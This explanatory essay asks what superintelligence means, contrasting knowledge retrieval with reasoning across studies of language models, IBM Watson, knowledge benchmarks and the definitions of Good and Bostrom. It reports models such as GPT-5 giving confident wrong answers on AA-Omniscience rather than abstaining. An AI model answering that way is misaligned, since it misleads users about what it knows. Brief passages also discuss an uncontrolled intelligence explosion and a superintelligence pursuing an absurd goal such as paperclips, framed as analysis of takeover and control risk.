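# What superintelligence means: knowledge retrieval, general reasoning, or something else

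## Retrieval, reasoning and the words for machine intelligence

Superintelligence is the usual name for machine ability far above the human level. In the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word, and that researchers mostly follow, it means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Two other terms cover less. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as chess or reading X-rays, and may handle it better than any person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though the people who define it disagree about which tasks, which humans and how to measure. (Since 29 September 2026 the US executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence", two capitalised words, for everything that the law calls artificial intelligence, which is a much larger class.)

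A web search engine can retrieve far more facts than anyone could learn in a lifetime, yet few people call it intelligent, let alone superintelligent. So when people describe a superintelligence as a machine that knows everything, as they often do in everyday talk, either they have in mind something other than knowing things, or they mean a kind of knowing that a search engine lacks. Deciding which requires first distinguishing finding an answer from working one out.

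### Three routes to one answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish retrieval from reasoning by how much the information is transformed between question and answer. Retrieval is finding or recalling stored information, from an index, a document or a model's own memory, with little or no change. Reasoning is deriving an answer that was not itself stored, through intermediate steps such as inference, calculation or comparison.

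Someone asked "On which day of the week did OpenAI release its language model GPT-5?" could find a news page that says "OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday" and copy out the last word, which is retrieval. Or they could take the date, 7 August 2025, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) and look it up on a calendar. Neither source alone contains the answer, so they get it by combining two stored facts. Without a calendar, they could start from the fact that 1 January 2025 was a Wednesday and count forward 218 days, which is 31 weeks and one day, so the answer is Thursday. The same method gives the weekday of a date ten thousand years away, for which nobody has printed a calendar.

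All three routes produce the same word, so a correct answer does not show how the system got it. This causes most of the difficulty in measuring machine intelligence. If a test question was in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, recall looks like reasoning, and experimenters have to build special tests to tell the two apart.

Wang and colleagues would count the calendar sum as reasoning because it is a calculation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, set a stricter standard. They treat reasoning as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps, so following a recipe with a fixed number of steps does not qualify. Their example of pure recall is a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which nobody could derive without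 having met the term. Their example of reasoning asks for the flaw in an argument about preschool programmes, where the solver has to try several readings of the argument before one of the options fits. They also point out that practice can turn a reasoning problem into a recall problem. A model that has met three school maths problems of some type may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has met ten thousand can solve the next by something like muscle memory.

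Generalisation therefore matters as much as retrieval and reasoning. It means success on problems that differ in structure from those met in training. For example, dividing by seven no longer helps to find the day of the week in a calendar with nine-day weeks and a festival day after each month that belongs to no week. A person who works out a new rule for this calendar has generalised in a much stronger sense than one who can only handle new dates in the ordinary calendar.

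The wider definition is probably more useful for comparing systems, because it allows for degrees. Wang and colleagues describe a continuum and sort tasks by which ability they need more, since most need both. For example, the longest of the three routes above began with a remembered fact about 1 January, and even a plain lookup takes a little interpretation if the page uses "launched" where the question uses "released".

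### What a language model stores

A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word (strictly a token, which is a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. This procedure doesn't index sentences by topic. Facts get into the weights only because they help with prediction. For example, the model can more easily continue "the capital of Texas is" if its weights hold some trace of Austin.

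In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings to measure how much they could store. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of 2 bits, and a calculation that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data.

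These numbers rule out a model containing a copy of its training text. At 3.6 bits each, eight billion parameters hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at 7 terabytes of text, about two thousand times as much. Their estimate looks low, since at the usual four characters or so per English token the text would be nearer 60 terabytes. The largest model in their study had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the result to eight billion is an extrapolation, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of many hundreds to change the conclusion. On real text, their models stored specific details until they ran out of capacity, then increasingly learned reusable patterns.

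Models can also sometimes combine stored facts without writing out the steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", alongside a shortcut that led straight to the answer. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose the published cases from the successes, so the result shows that two-step recall happens, but not how often.

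Language models do not easily learn to answer questions that take two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested one of the simplest such questions, which required models to follow a link from one person to another and then give the second person's birth year. Models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half right, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question.

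A model can also store a fact and fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it in its original passage, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and from both directions. For example, a model may correctly state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked who played their first gig there. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but with their step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off they could not recall 25 to 33% of them. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the 95 to 98% figure surely overstates how many facts in general the models encode. A search engine can also miss a page when a query uses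 the wrong words, but its index still contains the page verbatim.

Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. This is odd if retrieval and reasoning are separate faculties, because a question about who played where has no steps to work through. To find the cause, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Most of the rest came from the model writing down related facts, which made the wanted fact easier to recall. When those related facts were false, a false answer became more likely.

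The two abilities can also interfere with each other. In tests reported in *RecaLLM* (2026), models looked up a value in a long list inside the prompt. Their lookups were substantially less accurate when they first had to solve a maths problem to learn which entry to look up, although they still got the maths right. A model's score on a quiz of plain facts therefore reflects both retrieval and reasoning, in a mix that changes with the settings.

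### Adding a search tool, and training on problems

Developers can also give a model information by attaching a search tool. A program sends out a query, collects passages from the pages it finds, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model's weights do not change. The retrieved passages are verbatim, can be newer than the training data, and come with a source that a reader can check, whereas a fact recalled from the weights is a reconstruction without a reference. In the weekday example, a search tool might supply the news sentence, or the date and the calendar, but it would not do the counting.

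The simplest retrieval systems search once, before the model starts to answer. This works badly when the need for a fact becomes apparent only halfway through a problem. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) proposes measuring the model's uncertainty at each step of its reasoning and searching when that uncertainty is high. The paper motivates this method by claiming that current reasoning models do well with facts they already have and struggle when they need one from outside. Researchers proposing a solution have some reason to emphasise the problem, but the claim fits the other evidence that lookup and derivation do not improve at the same rate.

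In reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, typically in mathematics and programming, and let it write out long attempts. They then adjust the weights again to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Marking an answer right or wrong provides very little information about the world, so this stage presumably adds few facts. It trains the model to use intermediate steps, such as breaking up a problem, checking a result, and dropping an approach that has failed.

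Written steps help for a structural reason. A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and Nwadike and colleagues argue from complexity theory that one such pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose length must grow with the problem. If the model writes down a partial result and reads it back, it can continue for as long as the problem requires. Under idealised mathematical assumptions, a model that may write *t* intermediate steps can imitate any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. This result describes what the architecture permits, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has learned to use its steps well.

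### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Psychologists made a similar distinction in people long before language models existed. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallised ability, and Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses their letters to show how much of the idea Cattell owed to Donald Hebb. Cattell described fluid ability as a general power to see relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. In his account, crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which fluid ability originally built but which no longer require insight. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* gives the current definitions, which are close to his. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to understand and use the knowledge that a culture values, and fluid intelligence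 is the ability to solve novel problems that earlier knowledge cannot resolve.

Crystallised intelligence includes more than retrieval. It also includes skill in applying knowledge, such as an experienced doctor's ability to recognise a rare disease at a glance. A search engine can retrieve medical textbooks but doesn't have this skill.

In healthy people the two kinds tend to rise together, because a person acquires knowledge by using fluid ability over the years. A vocabulary test is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to how someone will handle a new problem. Hebb, who tested patients after brain surgery, found that it could be misleading. A patient might have a "Superior Adult" rating in vocabulary but the score of a seven-year-old in remembering designs, and Hebb argued that a single overall score was useless for such a person.

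Machines look more like Hebb's patients than like healthy adults in this respect. A language model picks up its knowledge by predicting enormous amounts of text, and a search engine builds its index by copying pages, so either can hold a great many facts without being good at novel problems. A person who knew everything on the web would almost certainly be a genius, which is probably why "a machine that knows everything" sounds like a description of superintelligence. Inferring intelligence from knowledge is sound for people but needs separate evidence for a machine.

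### Four systems for comparison

Four existing systems are useful for trying out definitions, because each combines the two abilities differently.

A web search engine without AI-written summaries is close to pure retrieval. It indexes and ranks pages on more subjects than any human covers, but it barely transforms the information it returns. Any definition of intelligence that includes such a search engine therefore describes access to information rather than intelligence.

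A chess engine is nearly the reverse. It examines huge numbers of positions, uses what it has found so far to pick the next line to explore, and stops when the result is good enough or time runs out. This is very close to what Nwadike and colleagues mean by reasoning. Many engines also use some retrieval, consulting stored opening moves and tables of solved endgames. Human champions have been unable to beat the best engines for about twenty years, but these engines are useless for anything except chess, so a definition that includes them cannot require breadth.

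GPT-5, released in August 2025, combines both ends of the continuum. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model that answers most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the question's difficulty, the need for tools and what the user asks for. The same question may therefore get quick recall one time and a long derivation another. Researchers have had a year to measure GPT-5, so independent results are available to compare with each definition.

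GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Of the four systems, Astra has the strongest claim to be both broad and good at new problems. Comparing it with GPT-5, which OpenAI released thirteen months earlier, also shows whether a definition's verdict changes as systems improve.

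## IBM Watson and machines that know more than any person

In February 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat the two most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues on almost any subject. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Watson had no internet connection and searched its own store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books. It is a clear case of a machine outdoing people at answering questions mainly by retrieval. If superintelligence meant only knowing more than any person, Watson would be an early candidate.

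### How Watson answered a clue

An ordinary search engine would have lost badly at *Jeopardy!*. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that to compete with champions, a machine had to answer about 70% of clues in three seconds or less and get more than 80% of those answers right. IBM's existing question-answering system got 13% of 500 old clues right. Looking up answers in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues, because the clues cover too many kinds of thing and are worded in too many ways.

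Watson first parsed the question's grammar and picked out the word that gave the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. It also split compound clues into parts. One clue asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, so Watson had to find the four countries and then compare their positions.

Next, several search programs ran queries built from the clue and extracted a few hundred candidate answers from the results. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Watson could not answer the other clues correctly, because the later stages could only choose among the candidates. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

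In the third stage, Watson searched again with each candidate answer added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence it found. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, for which Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Programs that counted matching words scored Ford and Nixon almost equally, but a program that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher because he is the object of "pardoned". Other programs checked places and dates. One of these ruled out Thoreau as the answer to a clue about a tax collector in 1594, because he was born in 1817.

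Watson then merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into a single confidence, using weights set by machine learning on old clues with known answers. Finally, it used this confidence and the state of the game to decide whether to buzz. A wrong answer costs money in *Jeopardy!*, so a player needs a good estimate of its own reliability nearly as much as it needs the knowledge itself. The whole process took two hours per clue on one processor, but only three to five seconds on 2,500 processor cores. By 2010, Watson could answer 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right.

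Watson did some reasoning, at least by the wider standard of Wang and colleagues, because comparing dates and splitting clues both transform the stored information. But it did very little by the stricter standard of Nwadike and colleagues, since its stages ran in much the same order whatever the results. Most of the system was used to choose between answers that somebody had already written down.

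Watson's most famous mistake came in the last round of the first match, when every contestant has to answer. The category was US cities, and the clue asked for one whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson gave "What is Toronto?????", the question marks showing low confidence. Silicon UK's *Lessons Learnt As IBM’s Watson Wins At Jeopardy* reports the explanation from David Ferrucci, who led the project. Category names in *Jeopardy!* often only hint at the answer, so Watson gave them little weight, and the clue did not contain the words "US city". Several US towns are also called Toronto, and the Canadian Toronto has a team in baseball's American League. Chicago was second on Watson's list.

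A person would use the category "US cities" to rule out Toronto, but Watson treated it as one weak piece of evidence among many. Its confidence in the answer was appropriately low, however, at about 30%, and it bet only $947 of the $36,681 that IEEE Spectrum reports it had before the clue.

### From quiz clues to cancer patients

Watson's accuracy fell even when it was given a different quiz. In 2008 it answered more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly but only about 35% of the more simply worded questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research competition. Over a few weeks, Ferrucci and colleagues added components for these questions and retrained the ranking model, which raised the score above 60%. The architecture was quite general, but the trained system had to be adapted to each kind of question.

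In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began to develop the Oncology Expert Advisor on top of Watson. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, it was meant to match patients with clinical trials worldwide. The University of Texas later audited the project, which had cost $62.1 million. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the audit's finding that, as of September 2016, the system was not in clinical use and had not been piloted outside MD Anderson. IBM ended its support that month. Nobody had adapted the tool to the hospital's new patient-record system, so it could not work with current patients' data.

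This audit is weak evidence that Watson gave bad medical advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the audit's title as "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", so it was about contracts and spending, and a hospital can waste a great deal of money on a tool that gives good advice. The project does illustrate how much a retrieval system depends on the information stored in it. For the quiz, IBM's researchers had years to assemble a store that contained most of the answers, and each clue was a self-contained sentence. A patient's case, by contrast, is spread over records that change every day.

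### Do language models know more than anyone?

People now make the same claim about language models. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believed GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, Hinton (2025) put the figure at thousands of times for large AI systems in general.

He doesn't explain how he counts knowledge, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since it has no agreed unit. But he is almost certainly right that models know more than any person. GPT-5 had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts Calderon and colleagues tested it on, and no person could memorise more than a small fraction of Wikipedia. It is harder to say how reliably a model can produce what it has stored, and how often it produces something false instead.

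Closed-book tests measure this by asking for facts without allowing a search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, software and engineering. They aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The test then reports three numbers:

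- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer, when it could have abstained or given a partly correct one.
- The index is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither gains nor loses points.

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy in 2025, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions (81% of the 61% that it didn't get right), which puts its index at about −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had a slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but led the index with 4.8 because it guessed less often. Watson, unlike GPT-5, was usually right when it answered, although its clues were much easier.

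Models have improved quickly since then. The best accuracy on the same question set reached 57% in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. By early September, *AA-Omniscience* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy, while GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44. The third-highest accuracy was 65%, and Astra was not in the top three, so it got at most about 65% of the questions right. With an index of 44, it therefore got at most about 21% wrong, less than half of GPT-5's share.

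Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with these. On the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a best accuracy of 68%, and a lowest hallucination rate of 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A low hallucination rate means little without the accuracy. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. In 2025, a model that never answered would have scored 0 on the index and placed fourth out of 36.

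These percentages do not measure what share of human knowledge a model has, because the test's designers picked questions that were difficult for models. There is also no human score for comparison. A specialist might well beat every model on one of the 42 topics, but that would not refute Hinton's claim about any one person, since nobody is a specialist in all of them.

Recall and general ability are also less closely linked than one might expect. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored higher on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking and other newer models that do better across a broad range of tests. Part of the difference comes from how often each model declines to answer, but ranking models by reliable knowledge still gives a different order from ranking them by overall capability.

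### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a harder exam that mixes recall with reasoning. It contains 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each with a short, checkable answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives two examples that need quite different abilities. The first is to name Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, and the second is to work out how the forces relate when a block slides on a frictionless rail while attached to a massless rod.

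The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tried to exclude questions that a web search could easily answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) explains that they ran models with and without search, flagged questions that a model got right only with search, and checked by hand whether the answer was easy to find. If this worked, simple lookup should add little to a score, and a model with tools should gain mostly on questions that require both searching and reasoning. But the filter used search models from early 2025, and better ones can probably find answers that those missed. The questions are also public now, so a model with web access might find a copy of the exam. A higher score with tools could therefore come from combining search with reasoning, from better lookup, or from finding the exam itself, and only the model's search records would show which.

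When the exam launched in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 model had the top score, 8.3%. Scores were low partly because the organisers had rejected every question that the models they tried could answer. By 12 February 2026 the top score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Human experts score well above that in their own fields, at around 90%, but the exam covers more than a hundred subjects, so any one person would probably score far below Gemini on the whole exam.

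Scores near 100% would be suspicious, since some of the official answers are wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that only about half the answers were fully valid among the questions it identified as problematic. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions split equally between knowledge and reasoning. Scale AI itself cautions that a high score on the original exam would not alone suggest AGI.

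### Is breadth itself a form of superintelligence?

The best case for this is that useful ideas often connect distant fields. For example, the physics equation for heat flow also gives the price of simple stock options after a change of variables. An economist who had never seen the heat equation could not have noticed this. The 42 topics in AA-Omniscience form 861 pairs, and someone who masters two topics covers one pair. A model with expert knowledge of all 42 would cover every pair and might see links that no specialist could. A team of 42 specialists is a poor substitute, because each would have to know what to ask the others. A language model also has an advantage over Watson here, because it stores its facts in one set of weights, where they can sometimes combine, as in the Dallas example.

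Hinton thinks that AI systems know thousands of times as much as any one person, yet are about as creative as an average person and nowhere near Newton or Shakespeare. This view, from his own essay, is a partial reply to the idea that breadth of knowledge is enough to produce new connections. If it were enough, these systems should be far more creative than they are. Newton was more creative than they are, even though he knew less physics than a good undergraduate does today.

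To link two facts, a system must have both, pick them out of an enormous number of possible pairs that are mostly worthless, and check that the link holds. A search engine has indexed the heat equation and the option price but doesn't connect them. Language models do better, but those in *Physics of Language Models* often failed at even simple two-step questions.

Hinton's judgement of creativity is an impression from December 2025, and AI systems have done more since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. It is hard to credit this progress to breadth of knowledge, though, because developers have improved their models' reasoning and knowledge at the same time. Settling this would require comparing models that reason equally well but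 know different amounts. Until then, the reply looks stronger. Breadth probably raises the limit on what a good reasoner can discover, but there is little evidence that it can replace reasoning.

Defining superintelligence as "knows more than any person" also gives odd results for the four comparison systems. If knowing means holding information, even a web search engine is superintelligent. If it means answering correctly from memory and abstaining otherwise, the search engine does not qualify, because the reader has to find the answer in the pages it returns. The chess engine does not qualify under either definition. Under the second definition, GPT-5 is doubtful because it gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience, while there is a good case that Astra qualifies. But Watson would also qualify, at least for quiz clues, even though it could give an answer only if its search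 had already found the parts of that answer.

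## Good and Bostrom: outperforming humans in almost every domain

Watson could beat people at a quiz by searching a store of documents, so a definition of superintelligence has to require more than good answers to factual questions. Most researchers use definitions that require outperforming humans in nearly every intellectual activity. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote the earliest well-known definition of this kind.

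### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass" even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He then used the definition as the first step of an argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
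3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument uses only a small part of the definition, since a machine that was excellent at designing machines could set off the explosion even if it couldn't write good poetry. Step 4 also needs a premise that Good didn't state, that each generation's gain in design skill is enough to find the next improvement, even after the easy ones have run out. His claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. He also wrongly thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in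 the twentieth century.

Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and that the computers of his day could already store that many. He was impressed by how quickly people can recall the right memory from a few clues. He treated recall as a statistical problem, in which the brain has to estimate which memory the clues point to, even when it has never met that combination before. Recall would then involve some inference, which fits the finding of Gekhman and colleagues that a language model recalls more facts when it first writes down related ones.

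But Good also wrote that the greatest mental achievements depend on more than memory. He expected the machine's core to be a very large artificial neural network, based on a modified version of Hebb's theory of the brain and taught partly by reward and punishment. He would attach a large but fairly slow "information-retrieval installation" to it, because this would add little to the total cost. This design is quite close to a modern language model with a search tool.

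He was also suspicious of machines that win by recall. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in it, and Good called this "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, keeping the two bishops on squares of opposite colours. This gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so memorised openings become useless while the general principles of chess still apply.

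### Bostrom's two sentences

Nick Bostrom gave his first definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and a shorter one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both definitions differ in small but important ways from Good's and from each other.

| Source | By how much | Better than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities |
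| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "greatly exceeds" | humans | virtually all domains of interest |

The 1998 paper lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. None of these consists mainly of holding information. Bostrom made the same point in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), where he described intelligence as "not just book-smarts" but also creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The 2014 sentence omits the examples, though he presumably still had such abilities in mind.

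In 1998 Bostrom also discussed CYC, a project fairly close to the popular idea of a machine that knows everything. It had a huge knowledge base and a program for drawing inferences from it, and a team had been typing in facts and rules of thumb for more than a decade. Bostrom thought CYC might be good for some practical tasks but would hardly convince sceptics that superintelligence was on its way. He looked instead to methods that need less human input, such as neural networks that learn as a child does. He objected to how CYC got its knowledge, so his criticism doesn't show that he thought knowledge unimportant.

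Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Each part of this definition leaves something unspecified.

"Greatly exceeds" doesn't specify a margin, but it rules out a system that is only slightly better than people at everything. It is less clear which people the system must outperform. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay Keep the Future Human, points out that people vary so much in any kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level. If "humans" meant typical adults, the standard would be very low in specialised fields. Most adults know no quantum chemistry, so even a mediocre student of it would greatly exceed them. The definition makes more sense if it means the best humans, as the 1998 version did.

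Keep the Future Human reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform all human experts combined. A system that was far better than any one person in every field, but no better than a field's experts working as a group, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but only a "full" AGI by this stricter one.

"Cognitive performance" refers to results. The 1998 paper left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom's wording therefore doesn't rule out retrieval. A system that answered legal questions better than any lawyer would outperform lawyers at that task even if it looked everything up.

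Only the phrase "virtually all domains of interest" excludes retrieval systems from Bostrom's definition. Some domains require producing something that nobody has written down yet, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a treatment for a new disease, and a retrieval system can't return what hasn't been written. But the phrase excludes these systems only if "domain" means a kind of task. If it means a subject, a search engine already covers virtually all domains, even though it performs only the task of finding pages.

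The phrase is also unclear about how many exceptions "virtually" allows and whose interest counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a list of domains by defining intelligence with a formula. Legislators who borrowed Bostrom's wording still face this ambiguity.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms a superintelligence could take, and wiki entries on the Effective Altruism Forum briefly define each. Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* describes one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's work (2,000 hours) in two hours.

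Fast retrieval alone doesn't satisfy this. A typical mind can also plan a holiday, learn to play cards and notice that a friend is upset, and a search engine can't do any of these at any speed. How much speed helps a whole mind depends on how easily it can check its ideas. If checking is easy, a fast thinker can try enormous numbers of ideas, much as a chess engine tries moves. It is less clear that speed is enough when checking is hard, for example that an average physicist with a thousand years to spare would discover relativity. It is therefore doubtful that every speed superintelligence would meet the main definition, which requires exceeding people in virtually all domains, not just finishing sooner.

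Retrieval seems most likely to qualify as superintelligence in the collective form, since people often speak of pooling knowledge. Leo and Pablo define collective superintelligence, in *Collective superintelligence*, as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Merging a million search indexes would not meet this definition, because it would only produce a bigger index. The members have to be intellects, and to solve a new problem they have to combine what they know as well as share it. Watson's 50 or more scoring programs were a pool of this kind on a very small scale, but although they were good at judging quiz answers together, they could do nothing else.

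Collective superintelligence seems to conflict with Bostrom's earlier view. In 1998 he wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they are much worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he had evidently dropped the first reason, since he now allowed a group of minds to qualify. Existing organisations still don't qualify if they count as current cognitive systems, because a collective superintelligence has to outperform those systems.

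Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This definition is nearly circular because it explains superintelligence in terms of intelligence, but it does exclude a system whose only advantage is a larger memory, since that is a difference in quantity. The argument from breadth doesn't change this, because a mind that can consider more facts at once still has to pick out the connections that matter.

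Quality does not seem to reduce to speed. A person with enough time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, including that of a quality superintelligence, but somebody would have to come up with the program first, and a typical mind might never do so however long it had. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, suggests that Bostrom is really describing ways intelligence can be better, and that the collective kind is mostly a means of becoming faster or more capable. This seems right, and it leaves speed and quality as the two basic advantages.

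### Does Bostrom mean one thing by "intelligence"?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the same forum, accuses Bostrom of using three conceptions of intelligence and moving between them as his argument requires. They are:

- **Range**: being able to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform.
- **Quantity**: a single measurable amount of general cognitive effectiveness, rather like IQ.
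- **Planning**: skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

The essay finds the first switch in meaning in Bostrom's argument for rapid self-improvement, which he developed from Good's. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI because building AI is a cognitive task. This relies on the range of tasks a superintelligence can do. He then argues that its intelligence would grow faster as it increased, and he writes a differential equation for the growth. The equation needs a single variable for intelligence, so he must now mean a quantity. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, each may need its own improvements, and they may not all grow together.

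The second switch concerns goals. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be good at persuasion, hacking, strategy and research, which again requires range. But he also claims that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, even one as absurd as filling the universe with paperclips. According to the essay, this is plausible for a system that is only good at planning, but a system with the full human range could also reflect on moral dilemmas and on what makes a life good, and would be extraordinarily unlikely to go on caring only about paperclips. By the essay's admittedly subjective estimates, a quick takeoff is likely only if intelligence means quantity, the full set of powers only if it means range, and absurd goals only if it means planning.

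A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could improve itself along several variables at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning. The author answered that neither human intelligence nor the history of AI looks like this, and that Bostrom needed to give evidence for it.

A better reply is to define superintelligence by the range of its abilities throughout. Planning and AI design are both cognitive tasks, so a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains almost certainly exceeds them in these two. The growth argument doesn't need a single quantity of intelligence either. The variable can be skill at designing AI, as in Good's version, and the question is whether a system with more of this skill can use it to gain still more. The paperclip argument also still holds, because a system can think well about morality without being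 moved by it. The same commenter noted that some famous intellectuals had a deep grasp of literature or moral philosophy and still made terrible moral errors.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the explosion would be fast. Skill at designing AI might improve quickly while social skill or wisdom lagged behind, or the design problems might get harder faster than the designer gets better. The critic is right that Bostrom needs evidence for a fast explosion, which the definition can't provide.

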